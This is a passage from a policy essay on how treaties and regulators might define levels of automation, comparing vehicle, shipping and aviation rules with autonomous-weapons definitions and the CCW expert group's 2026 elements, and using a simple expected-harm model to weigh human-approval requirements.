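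The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains no SAE levels. A vehicle passes its self-driving test if it meets two conditions:

1. Its maker, or someone who adapted it, intended a feature to let it travel autonomously.
2. The feature can do so safely and legally, in the places and circumstances intended.

Under the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" when its equipment, not an individual, controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately if needed. The Act defines "control", a word that SAE International avoids by itself, as control of the vehicle's motion. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The government must publish safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

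After a vehicle passes the test, no one's duties change until the Secretary of State authorises it. A named company then becomes responsible for how it drives. While the feature is engaged, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences. The Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself unmonitored, which is similar to what California accused Tesla of doing.

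Britain's test requires both autonomy and good performance, whereas a car that drives badly can still be level 4. Requiring good performance suits a licence, because the state wants to approve only good systems, but it would undermine a ban. A treaty that prohibited weapons able to act "autonomously, safely and legally" would not cover weapons that act unsafely or illegally. A drafter could, however, borrow the definition of "autonomously" alone, which is functional and does not rank systems.

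The definition still has the weakness that Tesla's case exposed, because a manufacturer that tells the driver to monitor the car can say that the car is not meant to travel autonomously. Britain still gives companies reasons to seek authorisation, which lets them advertise a self-driving car and frees their customers from blame. How well these incentives work is uncertain, because the government planned to bring the full scheme into force only in the second half of 2027.

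### UN driving rules

In 2020, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems. The UN publicised it as the first binding international rule on "level 3" automation, but the regulation defines the system by what it does. Once the driver activates it, the system keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed for extended periods without further input.

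The regulation also sets requirements that a reference to level 3 alone would not. The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130. The car must check that the driver is available to take over. If the driver does not respond to a request to do so, the car must begin a manoeuvre to minimise the risk, no earlier than ten seconds after the request. The SAE scheme makes the driver responsible for the fallback at level 3, but the UN rule also requires the car to act if the driver has fainted or fallen asleep.

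National authorities test a vehicle type against these requirements and approve it, and other countries that apply the regulation accept the approval. Nobody has to decide what level the car is. However, a rule written for motorway lane-keeping does not cover a taxi that drives itself through a city. The Forum's 2024 guidelines on automated driving use a broader definition: hardware and software that can together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. California's definition uses almost the same words but adds the SAE numbers.

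### Ships and the four degrees

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, finished a review in 2021 of how its treaties would apply to autonomous ships. It sorted the ships into four degrees of autonomy:

| IMO degree | Who operates the ship | Seafarers on board |
|---|---|---|
| One | Seafarers, with some automated processes and decision support | Yes |
| Two | People in another location | Yes, and they can take over |
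| Three | People in another location | No |
| Four | The ship's own operating system | Not specified |

Degrees two and three differ in whether the crew are on board, and at degree four the ship's software makes the decisions. A ship controlled minute by minute from an office on shore, with no crew on board, is therefore at degree three. A ship whose software steers for hours while the crew rest on board may be at degree one, because some operations at that degree can run unsupervised. The IMO said that the degrees were not a hierarchy and that a ship could operate at several of them during one voyage.

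This did little harm to the review. Many maritime rules assume that someone is aboard, for instance to keep a lookout by sight and hearing, and the degrees helped officials find the provisions that would cause problems if nobody was. The degrees were much less suited to deciding what a particular ship must do.

The drafts of the IMO's code for autonomous ships base their requirements on functions such as navigation and how a ship performs each one, rather than on the four degrees. They also require an *operational envelope*, which resembles a car's operational design domain. The negotiators agreed that every autonomous ship should have a responsible human master, whatever its degree of autonomy. The master may be ashore but must be able to intervene when necessary. The IMO scheduled a voluntary code for 2026 and a mandatory one to be in force from 2032.

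### Aviation and the case for graded duties

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has made the best case for levels. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning divides AI systems into six classes, according to what the system does and how much authority the person keeps:

| EASA level | What the AI system does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full |
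| 1B | Helps the person to decide | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts as the person directs | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person who steps in when alerted | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

The order follows the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues used. Unlike the SAE levels, it can describe a tool for pilots, air traffic controllers or maintenance staff.

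A company seeking approval proposes a level and justifies it, and EASA can challenge the choice. A separate safety assessment considers how bad a failure would be. The level and the assessment together determine what the company must prove. Suppose a program recommends an airport when a passenger falls ill. At level 1B, the company has to show, among other things, that the pilots can understand the recommendation well enough to reject it. If the program also changes the flight plan under the pilots' supervision, at level 2B, the company has to prove more about how the program and the pilots share the work and how the pilots can take it back. If a wrong answer could bring down the aircraft, the evidence has to be stronger at either level.

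Misjudging the level does limited damage in such a system, because the severity of a failure still counts. But EASA's 2024 document is guidance and covers only levels 1 and 2 in detail, and the agency did not publish its first formal proposal for AI rules until November 2025. The approach therefore offers little experience with AI that acts without supervision, the kind a ban would most likely target.

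### The cases compared

| Rules | What the level decides | Who assigns it | What went well or badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Whether a manufacturer needs a permit, and some of the data it reports | The manufacturer at first; the DMV can now use other evidence | Driverless cars needed permits, but Tesla's level 2 driving stayed out of the test records |
| Texas | Whether a commercial operator needs authorisation | In practice the operator, which certifies its own compliance | The boundary is simple, but the state checks little in advance |
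| Britain | Nothing; the Act has its own test | The Secretary of State authorises vehicles | The test includes safety, but it has had little use |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Nothing; the rule defines a function | National authorities approve vehicle types | The duties are exact, but they cover one kind of system |
| IMO | Which treaty provisions needed review | Officials, for types of ship | The degrees helped the review, but the draft code is not built on them |
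| EASA | Which duties apply, together with the severity of a failure | The applicant, subject to EASA's review | Duties grow with the AI's role, but the detailed guidance stops at level 2 |

### From licences to a prohibition

California's rule is the closest of these to a treaty ban, since it prohibits autonomous driving except by permit holders. A carmaker that wants to sell rides without paying drivers must eventually admit that its cars drive themselves and apply for a permit. A treaty could keep the prohibition and drop the exception, but then a government would gain nothing by admitting that a weapon is above the limit. It would have a strong incentive to do what Tesla did and describe the system as supervised for as long as possible.

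California's remedy for this depends partly on the DMV's authority over Tesla. The department could call the company's engineers to a meeting, ask about a tweet and threaten its licence to sell cars. Rival countries have no regulator above them with those powers, but they could still adopt the rule on evidence. A treaty could provide that a party's declared level is not conclusive, and that manuals, sales brochures, exercises and public statements also count. If an arms manufacturer advertised a drone that "needs no operator", its government would have to explain why it had declared that the drone waits for prior approval.

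The phrase "capable or designed with the goal of" closes a loophole for cars, but it needs more caution in a ban. A wide definition works in a permit system because the regulator can approve whatever turns out to be acceptable. In a ban, the same words could outlaw a drone that always waits for an officer, because its software could also run without one.

Licensing also makes it easier to compensate for a badly placed threshold. California can now limit a manufacturer's fleet size or restrict where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles drive, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. If level 3 includes some harmless systems and misses some dangerous ones, officials can adjust these conditions. The parties to a treaty would have to renegotiate it, so they need better grounds for choosing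 a level than a licensing authority does.

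## Choosing what to grade: does a higher level mean more risk?

A treaty drafter who forbids AI systems to operate above a certain level of automation assumes that systems above that level are more dangerous than those below it. Whether this is true depends partly on what the level describes, so the drafter has to decide whether to grade a whole system, one function, or one kind of decision before choosing a number.

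### System, function or decision

Grading the whole system gives the shortest clause, such as "No armed drone may operate above level 5 on the Sheridan–Verplank scale, 2000 wording". But a drone does many jobs. Some drones can fly back to base by themselves when they lose their radio link. With the link down, no one can approve the return, so that decision is at level 7 or higher, and the clause would ban a safety feature. The parties could agree to look only at the drone's overall level, but they would need a rule for combining a 7 for navigation with a 5 for firing, and the scale doesn't include one.

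*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, points out that a system can be at several levels at once. Some functions may need a person's approval while the computer performs others alone, and the mix changes between take-off, the main part of a mission and landing.

Grading a single function avoids the problem. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) lists the tasks involved in an attack, including tracking possible targets, selecting one, aiming, timing the shot, homing in and detonating. A clause could cap target selection at level 5 without limiting autonomy in the flight home. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) records that a UN expert group on autonomous weapons saw the same difficulty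 with whole systems in 2018. The group warned that a general threshold based only on technical criteria could cause problems, partly because the functions of one weapon can have different degrees of autonomy.

Grading a function can still leave out what is at stake. *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (Scharre, 2015) compares a landmine with a toaster. Each has a simple mechanical switch and needs no person once set, so a scale that grades only the human's role puts them at the same level. To separate them, a clause has to name a kind of decision, such as the use of force against people. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons does this. But the drafter must then think of every important decision in advance, and a clause about lethal force may miss a program that cuts off a hospital's electricity.

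A drafter can combine the two and grade, for example, "the selection of targets for lethal force". Such a rule is narrower than one for whole systems, but two engineers would be much more likely to agree on the level.

### A simple model of harm

Even for a well-chosen function, a higher level may not mean more harm. A short formula helps to separate the causes:

**expected harm = actions × error rate × share of errors not caught × harm per error**

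"Expected" harm is the average over many repetitions. All the figures that follow are invented.

Suppose an army uses a program that proposes artillery targets, and an officer must approve each one. This is level 5 on the Sheridan–Verplank scale. The same army has a missile that selects and attacks targets without approval and reports afterwards, which is level 7. It uses the program far more often than the missile:

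| | Artillery program, level 5 | Missile, level 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 10,000 | 50 |
| Error rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors | 200 | 1 |
| Share caught by a person | 30% | 0% |
| Errors not caught | 140 | 1 |

If every uncaught error kills one person, the level 5 program kills 140 people and the level 7 missile kills one. A ban on everything above level 5 would remove the missile and leave the program in use.

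The ranking reverses, with no change in either system's level, if the missile's errors are bad enough. If each artillery error kills one person, the missile is more harmful when its average error kills more than 140 people. If its typical error is to shoot down an airliner with 300 passengers, the expected harm is 300 deaths, compared with 140 for the artillery.

The level does matter when everything else stays the same. If the army removes the officers from the artillery program, all 200 errors go ahead instead of 140, an increase of 43%. But other things may change too, because approval slows a system down. An officer who reviews 300 proposals an hour needs more than 33 hours for 10,000 of them. Without that delay, commanders could use the program for 100,000 attacks in the same period, and 2,000 errors would go ahead. High levels are a good reason to worry because they make very large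 numbers of actions possible.

Requiring approval can also lead to deaths, which the formula omits because it includes only wrong actions. If an officer takes twenty seconds to approve each interceptor, some incoming missiles will get through. A fair comparison would add the harm from actions that came too late.

The average also doesn't show how likely the errors are to happen together. If the missile's 50 attacks fail independently of each other, there is a 64% chance of at least one error and almost no chance of ten. If they all depend on the same faulty software and fail together, the average is still one error, but it comes from a 2% chance of 50 errors at once. A government that fears an accidental war should care much more about the second case. Prior approval may also help most in that case, since an officer who approves attacks one at a time could stop after the first few went wrong.

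### Iron Dome and the Harpy

Real weapons differ in the same ways. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition includes weapons that a person supervises. It covers Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, and Germany's MANTIS, which protects military bases from rockets and shells. It also covers Israel's Harpy, a *loitering munition* that flies around an area looking for enemy radars and dives into one when it finds it.

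By 2015, at least 30 countries were using or developing defensive systems of this general kind, according to Scharre and Horowitz. They found that the systems defended occupied bases and vehicles and fired at objects, not people. The operators were close enough to switch the equipment off by hand if the software failed or an enemy hacked it. Even if they were too late to prevent the first wrong shot, they could prevent more.

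The Harpy's user knows only that it will attack some radar within a wide area. The original version can fly for at least 2.7 hours, and a later one for up to nine. In that time, a radar may move from an empty field to a site next to a block of flats.

In the terms of the formula, Iron Dome may well take more actions than a Harpy, since it can face a barrage of rockets, while a Harpy destroys itself in its only attack. But operators have some chance of catching Iron Dome's errors before they multiply, and a wrong shot at an object in the sky will often harm nobody. Nobody catches the Harpy's errors, and they happen on the ground, where people live. Defensive systems can still cause harm. The Defense Science Board linked friendly-fire deaths to new kinds of failure in more autonomous platforms, citing a study of the Patriot air-defence missile in the second Gulf War, among other work.

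A scale that grades supervision would rank these weapons sensibly, with the Harpy above Iron Dome. It would work less well for other pairs, such as the Harpy and a landmine. Nobody supervises either weapon, so they would rank equally, although the mine stays in one place.

The Harpy also differs from the HARM, an American anti-radar missile, mainly in how long it flies. Scharre and Horowitz calculate that a HARM stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. It can't search a wide area and would probably run out of fuel, so its user has to know of a particular radar before launch. The Harpy flies long enough for a user to launch it without having chosen a target, even if its sensor is no more sophisticated. The human's role therefore depends partly on endurance and range, which a level of automation doesn't describe.

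### What a single scale leaves out

At least seven properties can change the expected harm without changing the level:

| Property | What it mainly changes | Two cases that can share a level |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (where and against what the system may act) | Harm per error | A weapon in the open sea; the same weapon in a harbour |
| Duration | Number of actions | A sentry gun left on for ten minutes; one left on for a month |
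| Speed | Number of actions, and the share of errors caught | A program that acts once an hour; one that acts a thousand times a second |
| Reversibility | Harm per error | Delaying a payment; deleting the only record of it |
| Number of units | Number of actions | One drone; a thousand drones |
| Access (the equipment and accounts the system can use) | Harm per error | A program that controls an office's heating; one that controls a power grid |
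| Adaptation | Error rate | Software that stays fixed after testing; software that keeps learning |

Scharre and Horowitz add some military examples. A weapon fixed on a border carries a different risk from one that moves, and a malfunctioning bomber can destroy far more than a malfunctioning machine gun. There may be fewer civilians underwater than on land. They also think aiming at vehicles poses a different risk to civilians from aiming at people.

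Parties can write several of these properties into a treaty as plain numbers, without a scale. For example, they could limit the time between launch and attack to thirty minutes, or the number of units to fifty. Adaptation is harder to limit because it makes the evidence about the other properties less reliable. If a system keeps learning in the field, the error rate measured in a March test may no longer be accurate by June.

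### The dispute over scales

Engineers and psychologists have argued for years about levels of automation, mostly over whether they help people design good equipment. They have also argued over whether the levels describe real systems accurately and whether they predict anything, and these are the questions that matter for a treaty.

The Defense Science Board told the US military to abandon levels. It had seen programmes treat them as milestones, as if a higher level meant a better vehicle. Engineers then concentrated on what the computer could do and neglected how it would work with its operators, and their designs handled unexpected events poorly and needed extra staff. The board proposed examining each design from three viewpoints instead: who uses the automation, from a drone's operator to the mission commander; how the work changes during a mission; and which kinds of performance get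 worse when others improve.

The board wanted the military to use more autonomy, and complained that talk of levels encouraged fears of machines out of control. Its objection to using levels as design milestones doesn't apply to a ban, because a ban isn't a guide to design. Its point that one system can operate at several levels is probably the best argument against capping the level of a whole system.

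*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) builds on the board's report and argues that levels don't always have a clear order, because "autonomy" combines two things: *self-sufficiency*, which is how well a machine can manage by itself, and *self-directedness*, which is how free it is from outside control. Controllers let NASA's early Mars rovers do less by themselves than they could, because a mistake would have been so expensive. The article uses "over-trust" for the opposite case, in which a machine has a lot of freedom but too little competence.

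The Sheridan–Verplank levels mostly describe how much freedom a machine has, so two machines can share a level even if one makes fifty times as many errors as the other. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a level as a measure of danger, but less of a problem for a narrow rule about who authorises an action. For a single decision, a machine that must wait for approval clearly has less freedom than one that doesn't.

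Several airlines that had ranked cockpit automation in rigid levels dropped the ranking because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off in combinations that have no natural order. This finding comes from a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, cited in Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

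Defenders of levels base their case on predictions about people. Christopher Wickens, one of the psychologists behind the four-stage model, combines stages and levels into a "degree of automation", which rises as the machine takes on later stages of a job and more of each stage. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), he argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can answer doubts about its usefulness in design. The main prediction, given in a presentation published by NASA, is that a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when the automation works and greater problems when it fails. According to the presentation, designers can reduce those problems by letting operators see what the machine is doing.

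Endsley describes a related "automation conundrum" in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*. As designers add automation and make it more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and less able to take over. Experiments on human monitoring test this directly. Endsley treats the level of autonomy as one of several design choices.

The formula shows why such a prediction would matter. Suppose an upgrade to the artillery program cuts its error rate from 2% to 0.5%, and the officers come to trust it so much that they catch only 5% of errors instead of 30%. Over 10,000 actions, uncaught errors fall from 140 to about 48. Then the enemy starts using unfamiliar vehicles, and the error rate rises to 10% for both versions. Over the next 10,000 actions, officers using the old version would miss 700 errors, while those using the upgrade miss 950.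 In this example, more automation reduces harm under normal conditions but increases it when conditions change.

Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels of automation may predict performance in simple work, but they doubt that the evidence extends to complex work. An analysis of 18 experiments found that levels predicted performance, but only four of the 18 used participants other than students, and those four showed little consistent effect. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed nuclear plant operators worked in a full simulator at four levels of automation. The operators' routine performance and workload did not change with the level, and their awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the defenders would expect. Other researchers dispute the experiment's method.

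David Kaber, whose article prompted Jamieson and Skraaning's reply, holds a position between the two camps. He admits that the predictions are imprecise and the results inconsistent, but he wants finer levels rather than none. He thinks levels are handy and that researchers have nothing better to offer designers yet. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that seventy years of imprecise predictions are a reason to doubt the concept itself.

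Sheridan makes only modest claims for his own scale. According to Canellas and Haga (2020), he wrote in 2018 that he never meant levels as "a prescription for designing automation". He also cited the categories that the regulator NHTSA used for automated vehicles as an example of levels that did not suit their context. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that, in a commentary on Kaber's article, he doubted that anyone could make a science of dividing work between people and machines, and expected experience and trial and error to remain the main guides.

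A treaty drafter does not need to wait for this dispute to end. Even if the defenders are right, their predictions are about how operators perform, and a drafter also needs to know how many people an error could hurt. Their work would support the narrower claim that a human supervisor becomes a weaker safeguard as a machine takes over more of a job. The critics' evidence counts against rating a complicated system with a single number, but it gives little reason to reject a rule that requires a person to approve one specified decision.

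### Grading on several dimensions

One repair is to stop looking for a single number. Scharre proposes three dimensions of autonomy, which can vary independently:

- **The relationship between person and machine:** whether the human is in, on or out of the loop.
- **The complexity of the machine:** from a tripwire, through software that follows written rules, to a system that learns.
- **The type of decision:** what job the machine does, and what is at stake in it.

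A mine and a toaster are similar in complexity and in how much control a person has once they are running, but they perform very different tasks. A learning thermostat is more complex than a mine and much less dangerous, so a drafter who wants to limit harm has little reason to cap complexity by itself. Scharre concludes that people should ask which tasks the machine performs and which a person performs, instead of how autonomous the whole system is.

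These dimensions describe a system far better than one level does, but they don't capture all of its risk. They separate Iron Dome from the Harpy by supervision but don't include hours of flight or the size of the search area, which Scharre and Horowitz discuss as further features to consider. Others choose different dimensions. Bradshaw and colleagues use self-sufficiency and self-directedness, while Taddeo and Blanchard define autonomous weapons by their autonomy, ability to adapt, human control and purpose of use. A drafter who wants to replace the single scale therefore has no standard set of dimensions to cite.

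The larger cost is that the levels stop forming a line. Suppose one drone is under constant supervision but searches a whole province, and another has no supervision but stays within a single valley. Neither is higher than the other until the parties decide how much supervision is worth how many square kilometres. They could do this in three ways, each with a weakness:

1. *Ban a system that exceeds any one limit.* This is strict, but it could outlaw Iron Dome for its speed or a harmless survey drone for its range.
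2. *Ban a system only if it exceeds every limit.* A government can then escape by changing one feature. China's 2018 description of lethal autonomous weapons has this weakness if all five of its characteristics are necessary, because one of them is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. An off switch would take a weapon outside the description.
3. *Add the dimensions into a score.* The parties must agree on weights, and a government could offset a dangerous feature with a cheap improvement elsewhere.

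Negotiation also becomes harder as the list grows. With three grades each, three dimensions allow 27 combinations, and the seven properties that a single scale leaves out would allow 2,187. A treaty doesn't need to list them all, but it does need to define and translate each dimension and set a limit on it. Some definitions would be hard to agree on. Taddeo and Blanchard found twelve official definitions of autonomous weapons from states and international organisations, and they quote a UN research institute's warning that each side will seek a definition that serves its own interests. With more dimensions, each side would have more definitions to try to shape in this way.

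An easier fix is to grade one decision and add two or three limits stated in ordinary units. For example, a clause could require prior approval for selecting targets for lethal force, and exempt defensive systems that fire only at incoming munitions, stay in one place and have an operator beside them. For weapons that search for a target after launch, it could limit the flight time and the search area. Similarly, the UN rule for automated lane-keeping sets a speed limit and lists suitable roads instead of using an SAE level.

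The parties would still argue about the figures, since a country whose loitering munitions fly for nine hours would not propose a limit of thirty minutes. But they would know exactly what they were arguing about, and they could compare each proposed figure with the weapons they already own.

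## Choosing where the prohibition begins: lessons from weapons texts

Governments have argued about autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts weapons that are excessively injurious or have indiscriminate effects. The debate has produced several ways to decide where a prohibition begins. Some governments would ban only the most autonomous weapons they can imagine, while others define the weapons by function. Two scholars have proposed strong human control as a default, with exceptions that states agree on. In September 2026, the CCW's expert group adopted a text that does not use a levels-of-automation scale.

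### Banning only the top

In 2011, the British Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of using that understanding to choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight. It classed any system that fell short of this as "automated". The ministry kept this definition when it revised its doctrine on unmanned aircraft in 2017.

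Under the British definition, a missile that compares radar signals with a stored list was automated rather than autonomous, because it does not understand anyone's intent. This was true however long it searched and however little its operator knew about the eventual target. Britain could therefore promise not to develop autonomous weapons without giving up any weapon it owned or was likely to buy. A House of Lords committee criticised the definition in 2018 as out of step with those of other governments. The ministry later dropped the definition and did not adopt another. Its 2022 policy opposes weapons that lack "context-appropriate human involvement", which has the same weakness as Bessent's "involved".

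The old definition might also now cover planning software on a headquarters computer but exclude a radar-seeking missile, a result its drafters probably did not expect. A language model that turns a commander's two-line instruction into a detailed plan arguably understands higher-level intent, while the missile still does not.

France set its threshold almost as high. In 2016, it told the Geneva meetings that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist and that they implied a "total absence of human supervision", without even a communication link to the chain of command. It later distinguished *fully autonomous* weapons, which it would ban, from *partially autonomous* weapons, which it would regulate. Fully autonomous weapons could set their own objectives, or change their rules of engagement without a person's approval. Partially autonomous weapons could perform functions such as selecting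 and attacking targets within limits set by a commander.

Few generals would want a weapon that rewrites its own mission, so armies would give up very little under the French ban. Almost all the practical effect would come from the rules for partially autonomous weapons. Dividing weapons into these two categories is still more useful than the British definition, because a weapon that falls outside the ban has to meet those rules.

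China listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons in 2018 and used them again in 2022 to describe "unacceptable" ones:

1. The weapon is lethal.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and injures regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and can expand its abilities beyond what people expected.

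The Chinese paper does not specify whether a weapon must have all five characteristics to be prohibited. If it must, a weapon escapes the ban if its software stays fixed after testing or if it has an off switch. The fourth characteristic, indiscriminate effect, adds almost nothing to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China defines "acceptable" weapons as those that people can suspend at any time and that comply with the law of war, but these may still be highly autonomous. A government could support this ban and still build a swarm of drones that chooses its own targets, as long as someone could recall the swarm.

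The best argument for such a high threshold is that states find it easier to give up a weapon before they depend on it. In 1995, the CCW's members banned lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, before any army had made them a standard weapon. But engineers could already build blinding lasers, and inspectors could recognise them. There is no agreed description of a weapon that understands intent, or that expands its own abilities in unexpected ways, so a party could always say that its own system had not yet reached the threshold.

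### Defining by function

The US Defense Department sets its threshold much lower. Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated, which covers both Iron Dome and the Harpy. The department revised the 2012 text in January 2023, and Sari (2026), a University of Exeter working paper on target selection, still cites that edition. The definition does not require intelligence, learning or understanding. An engineer can apply it by asking whether a person or the weapon picks the target, and whether the weapon needs further human input before it attacks.

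Because the definition includes supervised defences, banning everything it covers would leave ships and bases less protected. The directive avoids this problem by requiring senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, instead of banning them. It exempts some systems from this review, including supervised ones that fire at objects, not people, to defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. All weapons within its scope, including exempt ones, must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

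A treaty that borrowed the definition would therefore also need the exemptions, and someone would have to decide whether a "defensive" system could protect a column of tanks advancing into another country. The directive also excludes mines and cyber capabilities, so a drafter who copied its definition could fail to cover AI agents that attack computer networks.

The directive also defines a category below autonomous weapons. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A homing missile that finds its target after launch can still qualify if the crew fires it so that its sensor will probably detect only the selected target. The same missile could therefore be semi-autonomous over empty sea but hard to classify over a busy port.

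Defining weapons by function assumes that people can tell whether a person or a machine performed the function. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* questions this. Before launch, people choose the criteria for a category of targets, build the profile that the machine will look for, and set how close a match must be. The machine then finds an object that fits. If an officer enters the profile of one model of tank, the officer and the machine each do part of the selecting. The article recommends asking which parts of target selection people perform before launch, instead of arguing over a list of verbs.

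The objection is sound, but the functional approach can still work if the drafter defines "select" as well as "autonomous". For example, a clause could state that a person has selected a target only after identifying that particular object, not just a class it belongs to.

### Strong control by default, with agreed exceptions

A drafter can rank levels of human control and require a high one, instead of ranking levels of autonomy and banning the top ones. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, set out five levels of human control in his 2016 chapter "Staying in the Loop". The last column of the table shows the closest levels on the Sheridan–Verplank scale, in its 2000 wording.

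| Sharkey level | Who does what | Closest Sheridan–Verplank level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | 1 |
| 2 | A program offers a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | A program selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack | 5 |
| 4 | A program selects a target, and a person has a restricted time to veto the attack | 6 |
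| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | 7 to 10 |

Higher numbers on Sharkey's scale mean less human control, so a clause requiring "a higher level of control" could mean either a higher number or more control. The effect of "no higher than level 3" also depends on the scale. On Sharkey's, it permits a program to pick a single target and ask for approval, but on the Sheridan–Verplank scale, it requires the program to leave the human at least a few options.

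Sharkey considered his level 1 ideal and level 2 acceptable if the person has the time and information to deliberate. He had doubts about level 3 because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion, and he rejected levels 4 and 5.

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, turned this scale into a rule in "Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems" (2021). By default, an attack must meet the stricter standards of Sharkey levels 1 and 2. States can allow less control for particular weapons and uses, but only by naming them in an international agreement. A shared conviction that the lower level still gives people three roles must support each exception:

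- A person acts as a safeguard who can help to prevent an unlawful attack when the machine goes wrong.
- Someone remains in a position to bear legal responsibility for what the weapon does.
- Moral agents, not machines, make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

A ship under missile attack shows why the rule needs exceptions. Suppose the radar detects eight missiles 15 kilometres away, each flying at 300 metres a second. They will arrive in 50 seconds. If an officer takes 20 seconds to choose each target, all eight take 160 seconds, and most of the missiles hit. With a veto window, the system could fire at all of them at once while the officer watched for a friendly aircraft. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that a veto can be enough for defensive systems that fire only at objects.

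If engineers invent a weapon that nobody foresaw, Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule requires strong human control over it until the parties agree otherwise, whereas it is acceptable under the Chinese criteria until someone shows that it has the forbidden characteristics. The more cautious default is a considerable advantage for a clause about AI, because the systems of five years from now are hard to describe.

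The default is stricter than many people would expect. Approving the only target a program suggests is Sharkey level 3, so ordinary prior approval would not be enough without an exception. The difference between levels 2 and 3 may also be smaller than it looks, because a program can satisfy level 2 by listing three ranked targets, and a tired officer will probably choose the first one most of the time.

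The greater difficulty is getting governments to accept the rule. Countries that already own weapons with less human control than it requires would ask for exceptions before signing, and a country that didn't get them could stay outside the treaty. If negotiators granted every request, the rule would restrict only new weapons, though it might still be worth having.

### The UN elements of September 2026

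The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, in which governments negotiate with advice from lawyers, officers and engineers, spent 30 days of formal meetings on a text between 2024 and 2026. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contains "elements of an instrument", which are non-binding building blocks for a possible agreement. The UN's disarmament office lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). Anyone citing the elements should check that they have this version, because the group also published drafts in December, June, July and on 3 September, and delegates changed important parts in the last two days.

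The elements start with a description of lethal autonomous weapons in paragraph 25. During the debate, Nigeria's delegate summarised the draft as covering a system's capacity to identify, select and engage targets without intervention by a human operator, according to a UN transcript. This is a functional definition like the American one. In the session a few hours before adoption, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained how to read the paragraph, according to an automatic UN transcript.

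He said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows. The group had considered and rejected wording based on what a system was designed to do or on its primary function, so the elements depart from the "specifically designed" test in the 1995 laser ban. An arms manufacturer cannot escape the description by writing in the manual, as Tesla did for its cars, that an operator should supervise the weapon. However, like "capable" in California's rules, the words may also cover a drone that always waits for an officer's approval, because they describe what a system can do rather than how much autonomy a commander permits.

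In den Bosch also explained that a weapon falls outside the description when the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. It does not fall outside when they have chosen only a category and the system decides which members to attack. For example, a missile fired at six tanks that an officer has picked out crossing a bridge falls outside, while a missile sent to look for tanks falls inside. This answers much of the Lieber Institute's objection, which was to an earlier draft.

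In a working paper on the July draft, the International Committee of the Red Cross called the description "workable and principled" and warned against narrowing it (ICRC 2026). The US delegation told a later meeting that agreement on such a description had "long eluded us". The United States and China both joined the consensus, so they have accepted a common description of an autonomous weapon, which the Trump–Xi understanding lacks.

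### What the elements forbid and require

The elements take a two-tier approach to weapons that fit the description, prohibiting some and regulating others. The prohibitions cover systems that cannot comply with *international humanitarian law*, the law that governs how armies fight. Among other things, this law requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive. A missile battery that defends a ship can be an autonomous weapon under the elements and remain lawful without a special exemption.

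The drawback is that the prohibitions add little to existing law. Türkiye stated before adoption that it understood "must" in several paragraphs to reflect obligations that states already have. A government that wants to use a doubtful weapon will rely on its own lawyers to find that the weapon complies. A challenger would then need to show that the weapon could not be used lawfully, rather than only that it chose its target, as under a functional ban. Whether lawful use was possible may depend on where the army sent the weapon and what its commanders knew.

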